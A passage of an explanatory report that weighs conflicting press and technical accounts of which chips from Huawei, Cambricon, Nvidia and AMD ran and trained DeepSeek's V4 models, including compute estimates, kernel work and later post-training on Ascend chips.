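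The article concluded that DeepSeek was quietly testing V4.1-Pro. That is possible, but DeepSeek had said in September that it would send API requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, so the developer may have measured V4.1-Flash without knowing it. The article also reported hopes of an official release the following week, but DeepSeek released only its new API services that week.

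## Optimised for Huawei and Cambricon chips

V4 ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips on its release day, which fits the Financial Times' report that DeepSeek had worked with both companies. It also ran on Nvidia chips that day, although Reuters had reported that DeepSeek gave Nvidia no early access. DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it trained V4 on, so a US official's allegation that it used banned Nvidia Blackwell chips remains unproven.

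Coverage often merged these reports into one story. The full headline of Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) ends with "built on Chinese chips", which could refer to training the model, running it or both. A company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and run it on Huawei's, so the Financial Times and the American official could both be right.

### Training and inference

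Inference means running a finished model, so the chips only have to calculate the next token. In training, the chips make the same calculation, compare the prediction with the real text, work backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust the parameters slightly. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction. Training therefore needs about six operations per active parameter for each token, and inference needs two. For V4-Pro's pre-training, leaving out the comparisons between tokens, that gives:

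6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

To finish training within months, a developer needs a very large number of chips working in step, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. For inference, a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can run V4-Pro, according to vLLM's launch guide. Training is therefore much harder than inference to move to new hardware. Chow and Chen write in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the most advanced Chinese models still depend on American chips for training.

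### Adapting V4 to a new chip

DeepSeek published one set of parameters for each V4 model, with no special Huawei edition. Optimising V4 for a chip mostly means writing software for that chip.

Much of this software consists of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Programmers write them with CUDA for Nvidia's chips and with CANN for Huawei's. V4 needed many new kernels because its attention was new. At the full context length, for example, a CSA layer has to pick the best-scoring entries out of about 250,000. A simple routine for this took more than 100 microseconds on Nvidia's chips, longer than the attention step that followed. LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang program for running language models, describes a faster kernel in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). This kernel takes about 15 microseconds, and it finds a cut-off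 score and keeps the entries above it instead of sorting the whole list.

That kernel relies on features of Nvidia's chips, so other chipmakers had to write their own. According to BestHub's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders*, Cambricon wrote kernels for V4's compressed attention and its experts, and built a library to speed up the compression step and mHC.

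DeepSeek wrote most of its combined kernels in TileLang, a language that hides some of the chip's details from the programmer. In *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义*, a report for the Chinese broker Soochow Securities, Wang (2026) argues that this frees V4 from CUDA because developers can compile the same TileLang code for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. But DeepSeek's own report gives faster development and good performance as its reasons for the choice, not portability.

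The software also has to match V4's number formats. V4 stores its experts in four-bit numbers (FP4), and some chips that can't calculate with these can convert them to the eight-bit format FP8. Wang explains that the conversion loses nothing as long as the scale factors of neighbouring blocks are not too far apart, because FP8's two extra bits for a number's magnitude can cover the differences between them. But storing the converted experts takes about twice as much memory, roughly 1.55 terabytes for V4-Pro.

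Engineers then have to check that the model still gives the same answers. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Over billions of additions, such differences can change which token the model picks.

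DeepSeek fixed the order of addition in its kernels, so that a token's output is identical to the last bit whatever else the chip is processing. Developers usually accept small discrepancies between different programs or chips. When LMSYS trained V4-Flash further on 32 Nvidia chips, it compared the token probabilities in its training software with those in SGLang. The logarithms of the probabilities differed by about 0.023, so a token with a probability of 50 per cent in one program might have about 51 per cent in the other.

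### Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chips

The best evidence that DeepSeek itself worked on Huawei's chips is a test described in its technical report. A model as large as V4-Pro needs many chips to serve many users efficiently, so the software spreads the experts across them, sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and collects the results. In DeepSeek's scheme, the chips calculate with one group of experts while the tokens for the next group are still arriving. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek tested this scheme on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and that the scheme made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast.

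The report also gives the speed of connection that the scheme needs. For each token and expert, the chips perform 6*hd* operations and exchange 3*h* bytes, where *h* is 7,168 and *d* is 3,072 in V4-Pro:

6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster one would bring little benefit. According to Wang, this should help Chinese chips in particular, because their connections are often a weak point.

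Chow and Chen report that in a livestream a few hours after the release, Huawei engineers said the whole line of Ascend supernodes, machines that link many chips closely together, was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) write in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei's chips had served part of DeepSeek's API since the first day. They also think V4's design was partly a response to the needs of inference on Ascend. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked on launch day.

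Huawei's newest chips were still scarce. Before the launch, The Information reported that bulk orders had pushed up the price of the Ascend 950PR by 20 per cent. According to Chow and Chen, DeepSeek warned that V4's capacity would stay limited until supernodes with that chip shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year. DeepSeek's English announcement (2026) leaves out the warning and doesn't mention any chips, so readers of that version alone could have missed the connection with Huawei. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) reports that in May DeepSeek made a 75 per cent price cut for V4-Pro permanent, but did not say whether a better supply of Ascend chips was the reason.

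Cambricon's chips could run both V4 models on launch day, and the company published its code, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). vLLM confirms that a separate plug-in for Cambricon's chips supports V4. But DeepSeek's report names only Nvidia and Huawei in describing its hardware tests. Cambricon may have adapted V4 to its chips with DeepSeek's help, as the Financial Times reported, or mostly by itself with early access to the model.

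The Financial Times was therefore right about Huawei. It was also right that V4 would run on Cambricon's chips, but DeepSeek's role in getting it to run on them has not been publicly confirmed.

### The head start over Nvidia and AMD

Reuters had reported that Chinese chipmakers got a head start. The table shows how far each chipmaker had got when V4 came out.

| Chipmaker | V4 models | State at launch |
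|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | both | worked well in vLLM and SGLang, but not in Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM |
| AMD | V4-Pro | ran, but too slowly to be useful |
| Huawei | both | served part of DeepSeek's API |
| Cambricon | both | announced as ready, with published code |
| Moore Threads | both | announced as ready, with software packages to download |
| Hygon | not specified | announced as ready |
| MetaX, Baidu Kunlunxin, T-Head, Iluvatar CoreX | V4-Flash | announced as ready |

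The entries for Nvidia and AMD come from tests by Shan and colleagues, and most of those for Chinese companies come from TrendForce's list of announcements. An announcement is weaker evidence than a test, because "support" can mean anything from a working demonstration to a fast commercial service. LMSYS listed AMD among the hardware that SGLang supported at launch, yet in the tests an AMD MI355X produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's software could not yet use V4-Pro's FP4 files and had to run an FP8 version.

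Huawei credited its close work with DeepSeek before the release, which supports half of Reuters' report. Nobody has publicly confirmed the other half, that DeepSeek shut out Nvidia and AMD, and both companies declined to comment in February. If DeepSeek did shut them out, Nvidia lost little, since most of the published set-ups for its newer chips worked without major problems and it reported more than 150 tokens per second per user on one of its 72-chip systems.

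DeepSeek had done some of the work for Nvidia's customers by publishing the Nvidia version of its kernel for spreading experts across chips. It did not publish the Huawei version. LMSYS also thanked DeepSeek for its "Day-0 collaboration", so SGLang's developers may have had help that Nvidia's engineers did not.

TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own program for running models, had more problems. One of its kernels was written for models that represent each token as 4,096 numbers, as V4-Flash does, but V4-Pro uses 7,168, so a safety check stopped the program with an error message. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the kernel, and for more than a week V4-Pro ran without crashing on the default settings but produced invalid text. Shan and colleagues eventually supplied the correction. With early access, Nvidia might have found the mistake before customers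 did.

AMD probably lost more than Nvidia from not having early access. Its engineers increased V4-Pro's throughput more than a hundredfold by the 26th day, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose routines with optimised kernels, and they could have done much of that work with a head start of several weeks. But Nvidia reportedly had no early access either, and Shan and colleagues attribute AMD's poor start to less mature software. In a February Reuters story carried by The Standard, Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, predicted a minimal effect on both companies, partly because AI coding tools were cutting optimisation work "from months to weeks".

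Gordon reports that a week before the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Instead, V4 came out on Huawei and Nvidia chips on the same day.

### Which chips trained V4

A senior Trump administration official made the Blackwell allegation to Reuters on 23 February. In Arab News's version of the report, the official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy in Washington answered with a general objection to export controls. At the time, Washington was debating whether to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, so officials on either side had reasons to talk to reporters.

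The official predicted that DeepSeek would claim to have trained V4 on Huawei's chips. When V4 came out, Huawei said that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to Baptista, who covered the release for Reuters. The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026) reported the claim as covering part of "the V4's training process", which could also include V4-Pro.

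Reports disagree about whether DeepSeek said which chips it used to train V4. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors, but Reuters, in a story in The Standard (2026), wrote that DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used. DeepSeek's documents fit Reuters' version better. The English announcement names no chips, and the technical report gives the number of tokens, the learning rates and the batch sizes for pre-training, but not the hardware. Gordon may have attributed Huawei's statement to DeepSeek. Wang calls V4-Flash the first general-purpose model publicly said to have used Chinese chips in training, but his chart on the subject cites an online forum, and his report recommends shares in Chinese chipmakers.

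Huawei's claim could still be true, because "part of the training" could mean several things. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time on inference, generating answers for the training software to score. DeepSeek reports that its scheme for spreading experts across chips made this kind of inference up to 1.96 times as fast. If V4-Flash generated some of its practice answers on Ascend chips, Huawei could truthfully say the chips were used in training, even if every parameter update ran on Nvidia chips. The 36Kr article on V4's delay went further and described DeepSeek moving its training software to Ascend, but it relied on unnamed insiders.

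DeepSeek probably trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a training framework built on V3's, which dates from when DeepSeek relied on Nvidia. The report also discusses Nvidia's matrix library and the internal units of Nvidia's chips when it explains how DeepSeek made training reproducible. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*.

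None of this shows that the chips were Blackwells. LMSYS used DeepSeek's published expert kernel on Blackwell chips at launch, which suggests that DeepSeek's engineers had some to test it on. But testing requires only a few chips, and those could have been outside China. The Information's December report of smuggled Blackwells makes the official's account plausible, but all the sources are anonymous and neither report came with public evidence. It remains unsettled whether DeepSeek used Blackwells and how much of the training it did on Ascend.

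### Later training on Huawei's chips

Outside researchers have since shown that Ascend chips can train V4 further. Shenzhen's city government announced that a group including Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. In July 2026, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute described what appears to be the same project in *SLAI T-Rex*.

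The institute trained both V4 models to solve problems in operations research, the mathematics of tasks such as scheduling deliveries. The training could change all of each model's parameters, not just a small set added to it. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent, and V4-Flash's from 60.5 to 71.8 per cent.

At first, with the openly available software, V4-Pro's training used only 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical computing power. The institute raised this to 34.22 per cent with better kernels and a better division of work among the chips. At that rate, the same training job would take about a third as long.

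V4's attention was one of the main problems, taking up about a quarter of the computing time, more than the ordinary matrix multiplications and the experts combined. The chips spent most of that time moving data and working out which entries to fetch, while their arithmetic units were largely idle. DeepSeek may have had better private software, but the finding makes it harder to believe that it designed V4's attention mainly for training on Ascend.

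The study can't show which chips DeepSeek used. The institute started with a finished model, and the last stage of its training used about 10,000 examples, far less data than the 33 trillion tokens used to pre-train V4-Pro. Later training is also possible on other companies' chips. In the same month, developers got reinforcement learning for V4-Flash working on four AMD servers, as LMSYS's *Bringing DeepSeek-V4 Flash RL Training to AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs with Miles* (2026) describes, although AMD reportedly had no early access to V4.
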